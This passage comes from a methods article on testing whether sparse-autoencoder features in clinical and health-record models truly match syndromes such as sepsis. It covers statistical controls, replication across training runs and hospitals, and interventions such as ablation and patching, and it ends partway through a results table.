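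Strong associations can be just as unspecific. In *Glyph*, the unexplained liver feature, I87, was a more extreme case than the azotemia feature. It had significant associations with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, across all 11 disease groups. A feature for cytopenia (low blood-cell counts) was significantly associated with 89, and one for cholestasis (blocked bile flow) with 87. A tester who looked up any of I87's 96 diagnoses would find a very small p-value and could name the feature after that diagnosis. Counting how many other conditions a feature predicts takes a few minutes and would prevent this mistake.

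The p-values in *Glyph* are also somewhat too small, because the analysis treated each CT study as independent even though the 15,331 studies in its discovery tests came from 11,009 patients. If repeat scans added no information, a result exactly at the significance threshold would have a p-value of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the strongest results would still pass the threshold easily. For example, R85, a feature for cirrhosis, predicted liver cancer with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻³⁹. The weakest of the 4,463 associations might no longer pass.

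### Controls that should fail

Even after these corrections, a feature can have a real and reproducible association with a syndrome label but a name that would fit a meaningless feature equally well. The tester can check for this by running the search and the labelling on material that should not produce a syndrome.

| Control | What the tester changes | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Replaces the dictionary's directions with random ones | Much weaker matches and vaguer names |
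| Untrained model | Trains the autoencoder on a model with random weights | No syndrome match once the diagnosis tokens are gone |
| Shuffled names | Gives each feature the name of another feature | Predictions made from the name fall to chance |
| Invented syndromes | Searches for arbitrary combinations of common findings | Clearly lower scores than for the real syndrome |

Shuffling feature names shows how much the specific names help predict when features fire. Suppose a language model predicts correctly whether features fire in 80% of new patients when given the right names, and in 52% when the names are shuffled across the whole dictionary. The tester then shuffles names only among features that respond to gravely ill patients, so that the sedation feature might be named "sepsis", and accuracy is 74%. Most of the gain over the full shuffle therefore came from knowing that the features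 respond to grave illness, and the specific names added six percentage points.

To invent a syndrome, the tester picks several common findings at random, such as a high platelet count, a laxative and eye drops, and counts patients who have all of them as cases. Each invented syndrome should have as many components as the real definition and be about as common as the real syndrome. The tester invents 100 syndromes and runs the full search for each.

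The invented syndromes' best scores will be well above 0.5, because the dictionary contains features for platelets and laxatives. They are therefore a tougher comparison than shuffled labels. If the real syndrome's best feature scores 0.85 and 22 of the 100 invented syndromes score at least as high, the match shows only that the dictionary represents common findings. The same formula as before gives a p-value of 23/101, or 0.23.

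Some invented combinations turn out to be real. For example, high glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so high glucose and low sodium can occur together even though the combination looks arbitrary. A clinician should therefore remove such combinations before the search begins.

The tester can also add a few of the invented names, with definitions, to the list of syndromes the labeller chooses from. If the labeller assigns "thrombocytic constipation syndrome" about as often as sepsis, those labels are not evidence that the features match either syndrome.

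### Untrained models get good names too

The evidence that such controls are necessary comes mostly from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions with random weights. A language model named 100 features from each autoencoder. It then saw text with certain words marked and had to judge, from the name alone, whether the feature fired on those words.

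In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. But the method did give low scores, close to chance, when the team replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time the word appeared.

One likely reason is that a random network passes on structure already in its input. If an input $x$ is a sum of a few items, $x = Dz$ where most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but an autoencoder can still find the same few items. Heap and colleagues showed this in toy models, where random networks sometimes made the structure sparser, but they left open which mechanism explains the Pythia results.

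Health records have the same kind of structure. An untrained copy of FlatASCEND would still receive the token DX:SEPSIS, so an autoencoder trained on that copy could easily contain a "sepsis" feature even though the model had learned no medicine. Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy, after removing the diagnosis tokens from the inputs to both, would show how much of a match comes from training.

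Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture. Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few words at every depth, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. FlatASCEND's features also become more composite with depth, which is some evidence that they are not all copies of the input. But a feature that covers 30 types of token can also be a meaningless mixture, so breadth alone doesn't establish that a feature represents a syndrome.

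### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine what makes each feature fire. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions move a little during training, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

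| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from the feature's name | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature for a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similarity is striking, but the soft-frozen version is only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. The stricter versions did worse. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a name accuracy above 0.7, and both kinds of full freezing cut the share of variance reconstructed to about 0.6.

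The search for known concepts is the closest parallel to a search for syndromes. For each concept, such as a profession or the topic of a news story, Korznikov and colleagues picked the feature whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it. At one sparsity setting, the chosen features reached an accuracy of 0.70 both with a trained dictionary and with one whose decoder directions were random. With a random encoder, they reached 0.65. The researchers conclude that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

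A permutation test can catch an AUROC that is high by luck, but not a match that many random directions would also produce. If septic patients have different activations from other patients, many random directions will pick up part of the difference. Such a match will appear again in new patients, so it beats every shuffle of the labels. But it doesn't show that the dictionary learned anything about sepsis, since an arbitrary direction through the same activations would have done about as well. A tester therefore needs shuffled labels to show that an association exists, and random directions to show that the feature is better than an arbitrary one. The random dictionary should have as many directions as the real one and the same sparsity, or the comparison will favor whichever had more chances to match.

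The study also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though they reconstructed 71% of the variance. TopK, the type used for FlatASCEND, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. If this carries over to health records, a dictionary is least likely to contain a true feature for a rare syndrome, which is also where scores arising by chance are highest.

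### The case for the labels

Neither paper claims that sparse autoencoders find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on the technique. Heap and colleagues say their result concerns average scores, and that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

Other work shows that the labels can carry information. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which helped make the technique popular, tested labels on randomly chosen text to address the worry that they describe only a feature's strongest examples. Accuracy fell for everything, but the learned features still beat the baselines. Two further studies that Heap and colleagues discuss also distinguished trained models from random ones. One of them, by Bricken and colleagues (2023), used labelling scores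 in a one-layer language model. Heap's own results partly agree, since the random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia models and caught up only in larger ones. FlatASCEND is smaller than any of these models, so labelling scores might be more informative there, but confirming this would require running the control.

The other study, by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language. A single word already carries meaning and appears rarely, so a random network can pass it on intact, whereas a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) exists only in the arrangement of the pieces. Health records probably fall somewhere between the two. A token for warfarin carries meaning by itself, as a word does, but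 a syndrome is more like a fork because it depends on several findings and their timing. This gives some reason to expect that an untrained model would fail on syndromes once the diagnosis tokens are removed.

Not all features pass a naming test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. A language model named 100 of the sparse model's neurons, then used the names to predict whether each neuron would be active or silent on new examples, with an accuracy of 0.866. For an ordinary dense model, the accuracy was 0.565, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Widening the dense model to the same size as the sparse one raised its accuracy only to 0.667.

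Sparse features from an untrained model pass the naming test, but neurons in a trained, dense model fail it. This suggests that the naming score mostly measures whether a feature fires rarely and on similar inputs each time, since any such feature is easy to name. That property is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned the concept in the name.

### Controls in medical studies

At least one medical study has used several of these controls. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* looked for representations of the 17 broad chapters of ICD-9, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, in eleven language models that read hospital discharge notes. It built one direction per chapter, added that direction to a model's activations, and measured whether the model became more likely to name the correct chapter.

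For one of its controls, the paper borrows the idea of a control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019). The team shuffled the chapter labels among the notes, so that each "chapter" became an arbitrary set of notes, and reran the entire discovery procedure. A direction built this way should give little or no improvement. The paper's table of steering results includes figures for random directions but not for the shuffled labels.

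The real directions did better than random directions of the same strength in nine of the eleven models. In MedGemma-4B, the chapter direction raised the probability of the right answer by 0.6 percentage points, while random directions raised it by 0.9. The paper attributes this to a dictionary borrowed from the parent model. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, the chapter direction added only 0.15 points, but the paper lists a "chapter-specific" effect of 3.3 points because random directions lowered the probability by 3.2. Nearly all of that effect comes from the drop under random directions, so readers should look at both changes as well as the difference between them.

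The paper also used a permutation test when it applied its directions, without refitting, to questions written by patients. All five models scored higher than every one of the 2,000 shuffles. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.63, which again shows that a small p-value is weak evidence of a good match.

Controls for chance can't detect a name that is consistently wrong. In the paper's list of chapters, the names and code ranges are mismatched from code 390 onwards. "Diseases of the Sense Organs" appears beside codes 390–459, which cover circulatory disease, and "Circulatory System" appears beside the respiratory codes. If the labels followed the printed ranges, the direction called "circulatory" came from patients with lung disease. It would still separate those patients' notes from others well and outperform both shuffled labels and random directions, because the wrong name doesn't change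 which patients are grouped together.

ICD chapters are much broader than syndromes, and the study's four steering controls do not include an untrained model or an invented syndrome. Sainsbury and colleagues also compared features with randomly chosen ones in FlatASCEND, but they were testing the effect of changing a feature, not whether its name was accurate. A claim about a sepsis or cardiorenal feature would need its own controls, run on the health-record model that contains the feature.

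### Separate patients for discovery and confirmation

The simplest way to guard against a chance match is to choose the feature in one set of patients and test it in another. Before looking at any features, the tester randomly splits the patients into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping all of a patient's records in the same half. The tester uses the discovery half for every step that involves a choice, including searching for features, naming them, setting thresholds and building groups. The tester then writes down the chosen feature, its direction of association and its threshold, and scores it once in the confirmation half.

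With 50 cases and 950 other patients, each half has 25 cases and 475 others. The best of 3,000 meaningless features would typically score about 0.71 in the discovery half but only about 0.50 in the confirmation half, because a chance match in one group of patients doesn't usually repeat in another. A score above 0.60 in the confirmation half would be significant at the 5% level. If the tester checks five candidates there instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.64.

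When a signal is strong, a feature's score drops only slightly between the half of the patients used to select it and the half used to evaluate it. In one model in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, the average AUROC of the best features fell from 0.885 in the selection half to 0.877 in the evaluation half. A large drop suggests that luck played a big part in which features were selected, and the report should give both scores so that readers can see the drop.

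Splitting patients into separate groups can also keep decisions made before the search from biasing the results. *Glyph* used a validation group to choose 141 diagnoses from 1,278 candidates, based on which ones its models could predict best. It ran its association tests in other patients, so its correction for multiple testing didn't need to count the diagnoses it had dropped.

The confirmation half of the patients can be used for only one test. If the feature fails and the tester tries the next-best feature, or switches the definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to billing codes and tries again, the confirmation patients have become part of the search. A new attempt needs new patients or a statistical correction for every attempt so far.

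Splitting the data works poorly for rare syndromes because it leaves too few cases in each half. With ten cases, each half has five, and a meaningless feature has to score above about 0.71 in the confirmation half to be significant, even if it is the only feature tested. A permutation test on all ten cases makes better use of the data, but the best scores from the shuffled data will be so high that only a near-perfect feature could exceed them. The tester should then report a candidate match and look for more cases.

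## Repeating the match across training runs and hospitals

If a feature passes its test in the confirmation half of the patients, luck is an unlikely explanation for the match. But both halves came from the same hospital, and the feature came from a single training run. Retraining the sparse autoencoder may not produce the feature again, and the feature may fire for different patients at another hospital. The tester has to check for each problem separately, because a feature can have one without the other.

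### Why a feature can disappear after retraining

Training starts from random directions and adjusts them until the reconstruction error stops falling. Many dictionaries reach nearly the same error, and the random seed largely determines which one a run produces. One run might divide septic patients by failing organ, with separate features for lungs, kidneys and clotting, while another might divide them by the source of the infection. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the training objective gives no reason to prefer either.

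To measure how much survives, researchers train several dictionaries on the same model and pair up their features. They usually compare the decoder directions, $d_i$ from one run and $d'_j$ from another, by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In a space with 384 dimensions, like FlatASCEND's, the closest of 3,072 random directions would typically score about 0.18. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but it is still fairly lenient because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two directions.

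Each feature should also have only one partner, or a single broad feature in one run could count as the match for several in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here is an invented example with two features per run:

| | Feature X, run 2 | Feature Y, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, run 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B, run 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

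Pairing the two most similar features first would match A with X and leave B with Y, so only one pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with Y and B with X because this gives a higher total similarity (1.65 compared with 1.20), and both pairs pass.

### How many features come back

Sainsbury and colleagues used this method on FlatASCEND with three seeds and a threshold of 0.7. In layer 6, 21% of the features passed the threshold in every pair of runs. Requiring a match in every pair is strict; if every feature had the same independent chance of reappearing in each retraining, about 46% would reappear in a given retraining.

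Recurrence fell with depth, from 42.3% at the input layer to 24.1% at layer 3 and 19.8% at layer 9. The features in the deeper layers, where a tester would look for syndromes, are therefore the least stable. Even at the input layer, most of the simple token detectors failed to recur, possibly because the dictionary is much larger than necessary there. The outpatient vocabulary has only 220 tokens, which can be divided among 3,072 features in many ways.

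The team concludes that individual features are illustrative and should not serve as biomarkers. It contrasts its 21% with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported for large language models, and suggests, without testing this, that the gap is due to FlatASCEND's small size and narrow vocabulary. The recurrence figures come from the outpatient dataset, INSPECT. The sedation feature (696) and the white-cell feature (658) come from the MIMIC-IV dictionary, so either could be more or less stable than a typical INSPECT feature.

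Yeo and colleagues report results that look much better. They used three seeds to retrain their Temporal Island autoencoder and its selector, a small network that picks out the features behind each prediction. They kept the underlying clinical model, which predicts death in intensive care, fixed. They then paired the 1,280 features across runs by the input variables each one uses, and when several candidates were similar, they chose between them by when they fired.

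| Measure, averaged over matched pairs | After retraining | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights on input variables | 0.724 | 0.034 |
| Pairs sharing at least two of their top three variables | 77% | 1.2% |
| Similarity of timing within a patient's stay | 0.724 | 0.382 |
| Correlation of activation strength across patients | 0.408 | 0.093 |

Retraining only the dictionary, with five seeds, gave similar figures, so the selector was not the main source of the variation.

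### Why 21% and 0.724 are not comparable

The 21% is the share of features above a threshold, while 0.724 is an average. If half of the pairs scored 1.00 and half scored 0.45, the average would be about 0.72 and only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair scored 0.72, the average would be the same and all would pass.

Sainsbury and colleagues also computed their cosines on different quantities than Yeo and colleagues did, using directions in the model's activation space rather than weights on 135 input variables such as creatinine and blood pressure. Those weights show which variables a feature draws on but not which values activate it. For example, Yeo and colleagues' dictionary has a feature for severe metabolic acidosis and another for a stable acid-base balance. Both draw mainly on total carbon dioxide and base excess, so the variable-overlap test could match them even though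 one indicates danger and the other health. Matching on timing makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The design of the Temporal Island autoencoder also makes it more likely that two training runs will agree on which variables a feature uses. It limits each feature to a few variables, preferably from one organ system, so there are fewer ways for the runs to differ.

A further comparison suggests that the shared variables mostly reflect the data. When Yeo and colleagues matched dictionaries from different clinical models, 78% to 88% of pairs shared two of their top three variables, at least as many as between seeds of one model, but the correlation across patients fell to 0.11–0.25. Urea and creatinine rise together in any hospital's records, so nearly any dictionary will group them, whatever the model has learned.

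For a syndrome, the correlation across patients is the most relevant of these measures, because a sepsis feature should fire for the same patients after retraining. At a correlation of 0.408, a feature's activation strength in one run explains only about 17% of the variation in the matched feature's strength in another. Testers can calculate this correlation for any kind of autoencoder, so it would also allow a fair comparison between the two studies.

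### When the group recurs but its members don't

A syndrome could survive retraining even if none of its features does. Suppose one run divides 100 septic patients by failing organ and another divides them by source of infection:

| | Chest infection feature | Urinary infection feature | Abdominal infection feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung failure feature | 25 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Kidney failure feature | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
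| Clotting failure feature | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The best-matched pair, lung failure and chest infection, shares 25 of the 55 patients who activate either feature, an overlap of 45%. Someone comparing the features one by one would probably conclude that the sepsis features had not recurred, even though each group of three covers the same 100 patients.

There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in health-record models. Sainsbury and colleagues say that their main findings, such as the SAE features' advantage in predicting death from complete records, appeared stable across runs, though the features responsible varied. They did not formally measure this stability, and the advantage disappeared once they removed late events that gave away the outcome. The advantage also concerns the whole dictionary, not a small group of features tied to one syndrome.

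To test a group properly, the tester would:

1. Train at least five dictionaries on the same model, changing only the seed.
2. Build a group from each dictionary in the discovery half of the patients, with the same syndrome definition, search procedure and limit of three features.
3. Score every group in the confirmation half and report all the scores, including the worst.
4. Compare which patients the groups flag, separately for those with and without the syndrome.

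Step 4 separates patients with sepsis from those without it because any two groups that detect sepsis well will agree on most septic patients, so their false alarms are more informative. If two groups each fire in 90 of 900 patients without sepsis, they would share about nine of them by chance. If they share 60, they are probably detecting the same thing, and the tester can look up what those 60 patients have in common. If most have organ failure without infection, the group is stable but its name is wrong.

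The size limit matters because the model's activations are identical in every run. A large enough group of features can reconstruct almost any information in those activations, so a group of 50 would recur even if the dictionary had no useful structure. Running the same search on dictionaries with random directions shows how much of the agreement comes from the activations alone.

The tester can also retrain the clinical model. The new model's activation space will have different coordinates, so the cosine between directions from the two models is meaningless. The tester can still compare which patients the features flag.

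### Taking a frozen feature to another hospital

To test transfer between hospitals, the tester keeps the dictionary fixed and applies it to new patients. Retraining it at the second hospital would mix the effect of the new patients with the effect of a new training run. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for eICU, so their results don't show whether any feature carries over from MIMIC-IV.

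The tester also has to keep the original preprocessing. When Yeo and colleagues applied their MIMIC-III dictionary to later patients in MIMIC-IV, they binned laboratory values at the MIMIC-III boundaries so that "high" meant the same range in both. The clinical model predicted death about equally well in both groups, with AUROCs of 0.861 and 0.864. But about a third of the features (440 of 1,280) were never selected in the new patients, compared with 26 in MIMIC-III, even though both databases come from the same Boston hospital.

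*Glyph* is a much larger test of transfer. It used abdominal CT scans, the radiologists' reports on them and laboratory results from the previous year. A separate pretrained model turned each kind of data into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder for each kind on 14,652 patients from Stanford's main hospital. They then froze the 4,285 resulting features and computed them for three other groups of patients. They did not report retraining with other seeds, so the study doesn't test whether the same features would appear in a new training run.

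To name a feature, a language model compared 20 examples that activated it strongly with 20 that activated it weakly or not at all, then wrote a one-sentence description. The researchers named only the 397 features that predicted at least one later disease. To test a description, they shuffled 20 active and 20 inactive examples from new patients and had the language model use it to sort them. The description passed if the model sorted at least 30 of the 40 examples (75%) correctly. Random guessing would pass about once in 500 tries.

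Separately, they tested whether each association between a feature and a later disease held up in the new patients. They counted an association as replicated if it had the same direction and stayed significant at a 5% false discovery rate.

| New patients | Number | Report-feature names that held | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford main hospital, held out | 3,667 | 88.6% | 3,095 of 4,463 (69.3%) |
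| Community hospital | 17,224 | 76.6% | 3,314 of 4,463 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic, in another state | 6,085 | 86.7% | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |

The Mayo associations exclude laboratory features, because fewer than a third of the scans there had any laboratory results.

The names of report features held nearly as well at Mayo as at Stanford, but only about half of the associations replicated. Those names were also fairly easy to confirm, because the language model read the same kind of text that the features came from, and most of the inactive examples would have been nothing like the active ones. When the model had to judge image features from the accompanying reports, only 52.5% of the names passed. *Glyph* proposes testing names against clinically similar patients in future.

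### Reading a replication rate

The community hospital had about five times as many scans as Stanford, so weaker associations could reach significance there. Its 74.3% therefore doesn't mean that the associations were stronger. Suppose 2% of patients develop a disease, and a one-standard-deviation rise in a feature multiplies the odds by 1.15. The expected p-value is about 0.16 with Stanford's 5,137 held-out scans and about 0.002 with the community hospital's 25,803, so the same association would be significant only at the community hospital.

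An association can also replicate but be much weaker. The report feature for cirrhosis predicted liver cancer in all four groups, but the odds ratio fell from 2.45 in the discovery patients to 1.64 at Mayo. On the logarithmic scale normally used to compare odds ratios, the effect shrank by almost half. A report on transfer should therefore give effect sizes at each hospital as well as the number of associations that replicated.

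Replication doesn't show that a feature is specific, either, so a high replication rate can't make up for a failed comparison with look-alike patients. At the community hospital, the four features that predicted the most diseases (azotemia, low blood-cell counts, blocked bile flow and the unexplained liver pattern) kept 97% to 99% of their associations, compared with 74.3% overall. A narrower feature, for calcified coronary arteries and heart valves, kept all of its associations there. Severely ill patients go on to develop more illnesses at any hospital, so a feature that tracks general illness can replicate about as reliably as a more specific one.

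### Predicting a disease is different from detecting it

*Glyph* tested whether names and associations with later disease replicate. To support a claim that a feature matches sepsis, researchers would also need to show that it identifies patients who currently have sepsis at a second hospital, using the same reference standard. *Glyph* did not test this. It counted only diagnoses first recorded one to four years after the scan and excluded anyone who already had the diagnosis, so a patient with a sepsis code on the day of the scan would not appear in the sepsis analysis.

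A feature can predict sepsis reliably without representing it. The feature for metastatic cancer predicted later septic shock at both Stanford and the community hospital, because advanced cancer and its treatment make patients vulnerable to infection. Conversely, a feature that detected sepsis perfectly on the day it occurred might be poor at predicting who will develop it three years later.

To test whether a match found at one hospital holds at another, the tester keeps the feature, its threshold and the reference standard unchanged, then scores the feature at the second hospital against the same look-alike conditions. Adjusting the threshold for the new patients is reasonable in practice, but the tester should report the result with the original threshold first.

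### How coding habits break or fake a replication

At Mayo, none of the metastatic-cancer feature's 32 associations replicated, although 26 did at the community hospital. The feature's name still fit at every site, so it still seemed to detect metastatic cancer. *Glyph* suggests that differences in coding are the likely cause, which is plausible but untested. The autoencoder also reconstructed reports less accurately at the outside hospitals, which may also have contributed. A general failure of report features at Mayo is less likely, because the feature for calcified coronary arteries and heart valves kept 73.7% of its associations there.

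Missing codes affect some measures far more than others. If 410 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a feature that fires in 80% of those with sepsis and 10% of the rest has an AUROC of 0.85 and a PPV of 25.5%. If the hospital codes only 100 of the 410 cases, chosen at random, the AUROC falls only to 0.84, but the PPV falls to 6.2% because most of the septic patients the feature flags now count as false positives.

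Missing codes are rarely random. If staff at the second hospital code sepsis mainly in patients on ventilators, a feature that finds septic patients on ordinary wards will seem to fail at that hospital. If staff at both hospitals code this way, a feature that detects sedation will falsely seem to match sepsis at both. Shared billing rules make this quite likely, and adding more hospitals that follow the same rules won't expose the error.

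Late coding can also create false predictions. Suppose a CT scan shows cirrhosis, but nobody enters the code until 18 months later. The analysis counts this as a correct prediction of future cirrhosis, and this false result will replicate wherever doctors are slow to record the diagnosis. *Glyph* acknowledges that some of its associations may reflect existing disease.

The best protection is a reference standard based on measurements, such as Sepsis-3, applied the same way at both hospitals. If only codes are available, the tester can compare them with a sample of patient charts at each hospital. A known association is also a useful control. If high creatinine no longer predicts a kidney-disease code at the second hospital, the codes there are probably unreliable, and a new feature's failure to predict them is weak evidence against the feature.

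## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature can detect sepsis at two hospitals and reappear after retraining without affecting any of the model's predictions. The sparse autoencoder isn't part of the health-record model, so a feature shows only what information is present at one layer, and later layers may not use it.

The arithmetic is simplest at the last layer of a model that predicts death from a weighted sum of its activations. If $w$ holds the weights, and a feature with direction $d$ fires with strength $z$, the feature adds

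$$z\,(w \cdot d)$$

to the logarithm of the odds of death. Suppose features A and B both fire with strength 4 in every septic patient and in nobody else, so each has an AUROC of 1 for sepsis. If $w \cdot d$ is 0.3 for A, then A multiplies the odds of death by about 3.3. If it is 0 for B, then B has no effect on the prediction. In earlier layers a feature can influence the output by many routes, so the tester has to change it and see what happens.

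*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* found that the broad category of a patient's main diagnosis was about equally easy to read from the activations at nearly every depth of a language model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Adding the direction for a category to the activations swung the probability of the correct answer by 0.283 in the most responsive layers, but by only 0.022 around the layer where the category was easiest to read. Choosing the layer with the best AUROC would therefore have led a tester to one where the direction had little influence.

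II-Medical-8B, a medical model in the same study, is a more extreme case. It gave the same answer for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2% on a question with 17 options, where random guessing would score 5.9%. Yet its activations separated the categories more strongly than those of any other model tested.

### Which claims need this test

A claim that a feature contains information about a syndrome doesn't require testing whether the model uses the feature. A feature that groups patients correctly is useful for that purpose even if the model's forecasts don't depend on it.

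Claims about a model's predictions require a test of whether the model uses the feature. For example, the test is needed when an auditor concludes that a model detects sepsis from its physiology, when a display shows "sepsis feature active" beside a risk score, or when an engineer plans to fix a fault by switching a feature off.

A feature's association with the outcome doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In the dictionary that Yeo and colleagues trained, 385 of the 479 most frequently active features were significantly associated with death. One, labelled "vasopressor-dependent hyperlactatemia", had an odds ratio of 6.63. These figures relate feature activity to patient outcomes, and they would be the same if the model's later layers didn't use any of the features.

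### Three ways to intervene

For each intervention, the tester runs the model on a patient's record twice, once unchanged and once with the feature altered, and compares the predictions. The tester should decide in advance which predictions to compare. For sepsis, these could be the chances of a lactate test in the next 24 hours (lactate often rises when the circulation is failing), treatment with a vasopressor, and death in hospital. The tester should also include a few predictions that sepsis should hardly affect, such as the chance of a cholesterol test, to check whether the effect is specific to sepsis.

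A generative model estimates these chances by simulating futures, which adds noise. With 200 simulated futures and a true probability of 20%, two unaltered runs would typically differ by about 4 percentage points. Using the same random numbers for the altered and unaltered runs removes much of this noise.

**Setting the feature to zero**, or ablation, tests whether the model's predictions depend on it. The tester zeroes the feature at every position where it fires, because the model can use information from earlier events. Predictions won't change for patients in whom the feature never fires, but this is true by construction and isn't evidence that the feature is specific to sepsis. If predictions don't change for septic patients, the model may still use the feature, because another feature may carry the same information. The tester should therefore ablate the whole group of matched features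 together, as well as each one alone.

**Raising the feature**, or steering, tests whether the model responds when the feature is stronger. The tester takes patients with an infection but healthy organs and sets the feature to a strength common in septic patients. Going far above that range can damage the model. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, adding the correct direction to one Qwen model raised the probability of the right answer by 0.9 percentage points at strength 10 but lowered it by 35 points at strength 100. Too low a strength can make it look as if the model doesn't use the feature. A strength that worked in another Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 written diagnoses in a Gemma model, whose activations are much larger, and a random direction changed 12. Reporting how many predictions changed at all helps readers distinguish a failed intervention from a negative result.

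**Patching** copies the feature's value from one patient into another. The tester records its strength $z_A$ in a septic donor, then replaces the strength $z_B$ in a recipient of similar age and length of stay:

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (z_A - z_B)\,d$$

Records differ in length, so the tester needs a rule for matching positions, such as using the last event before the time window closes. Suppose the model gives the donor a 40% chance of a vasopressor and the recipient 10%. If copying the feature's value from the donor to the recipient raises the recipient's chance to 16%, the feature accounts for 20% of the difference. Copying the donor's entire activation at that position shows how much of the difference any single feature there could be expected to account for. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* did not extend its patching to patient forecasts.

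| Intervention | Expected result for a sepsis feature | Result that counts against the match |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in septic patients | Fewer predicted lactate tests, vasopressors and deaths; cholesterol tests unchanged | No change even when the whole group is zeroed, or equally large changes in unrelated predictions |
| Raise in infected patients with healthy organs | More predicted lactate tests, vasopressors and deaths, increasing with the dose | Changes only at strengths that no real patient reaches, or a bigger rise in sedatives than in vasopressors |
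| Patch from a septic donor into an infected patient with healthy organs | The recipient's predictions move towards the donor's, and the reverse patch lowers the donor's risk | A donor with organ failure but no infection has the same effect |

All three interventions need a control, because almost any change to a model's activations alters its output somewhat. The tester repeats each intervention with randomly chosen features that fire about as often and as strongly as the tested feature in the same patients. Matching only the number of features isn't enough. In FlatASCEND, 16 of 3,072 features fire at each position, so the average feature fires at about 0.5% of positions. If the sepsis feature fires at 5% of positions in septic patients, zeroing it changes about ten times as many positions as zeroing an average feature, which alone could make its effect larger.

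The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. Under the formula used in permutation tests, 10 sets can't produce a p-value below 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 sets.

### Removing the autoencoder's own errors

The obvious way to ablate a feature is to encode the activation, set the feature to zero, decode the result and put it back into the model. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the model's predictions can change even if the feature has no effect on them.

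In the earlier toy example, the autoencoder reconstructed the activation $h = (3.1,\ 3.8,\ 2.0)$ as $(2.94,\ 3.92,\ 2.0)$. If the tester ablates feature 1, which was already inactive, the model still receives the reconstruction instead of the original activation. Any resulting change in its predictions comes entirely from reconstruction error.

Sainsbury and colleagues avoid this with a method they call delta mode, which adds only the difference between the altered and unaltered reconstructions to the original activation:

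$$\hat{h} = h + \big(W_{\text{dec}}(z \odot m) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 0 for features the tester removes and 1 for the rest. The offsets cancel, so removing feature $j$ subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $h$. In the toy example, removing the inactive feature 1 now changes nothing. Removing feature 4, the combined heart and kidney feature, gives (0.16, −0.12, 2.0), which keeps the small part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

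In FlatASCEND, delta mode cut the noise 86-fold, from ±0.43 to ±0.005 in odds-ratio units. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so noise of 0.43 could easily hide a moderate effect or be mistaken for one. But if the dictionary missed some of the model's information about sepsis, ablation in delta mode leaves that information in place, and the model can still use it. A negative result therefore applies only to the feature, not to everything the model represents about sepsis.

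### The warfarin test

Sainsbury and colleagues tried these interventions on a simpler relationship than a syndrome, warfarin's tendency to raise the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly blood clots. The model's companion paper, *FlatASCEND* (2026), compared changes in INR with and without warfarin in simulated patient histories. It found that INR rose 0.052 more with warfarin, on a scale where 1 is the step from one fifth of the results to the next.

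The team then suppressed features that responded mainly to high INR results and measured how the warfarin effect changed. If the model relies on these features, suppressing them should weaken the effect, so the change should be negative. The team used 200 patients, 200 simulated futures for each arm, and 10 to 20 random feature sets per experiment.

| Experiment | INR features | Mean of random sets | Range of random sets |
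|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
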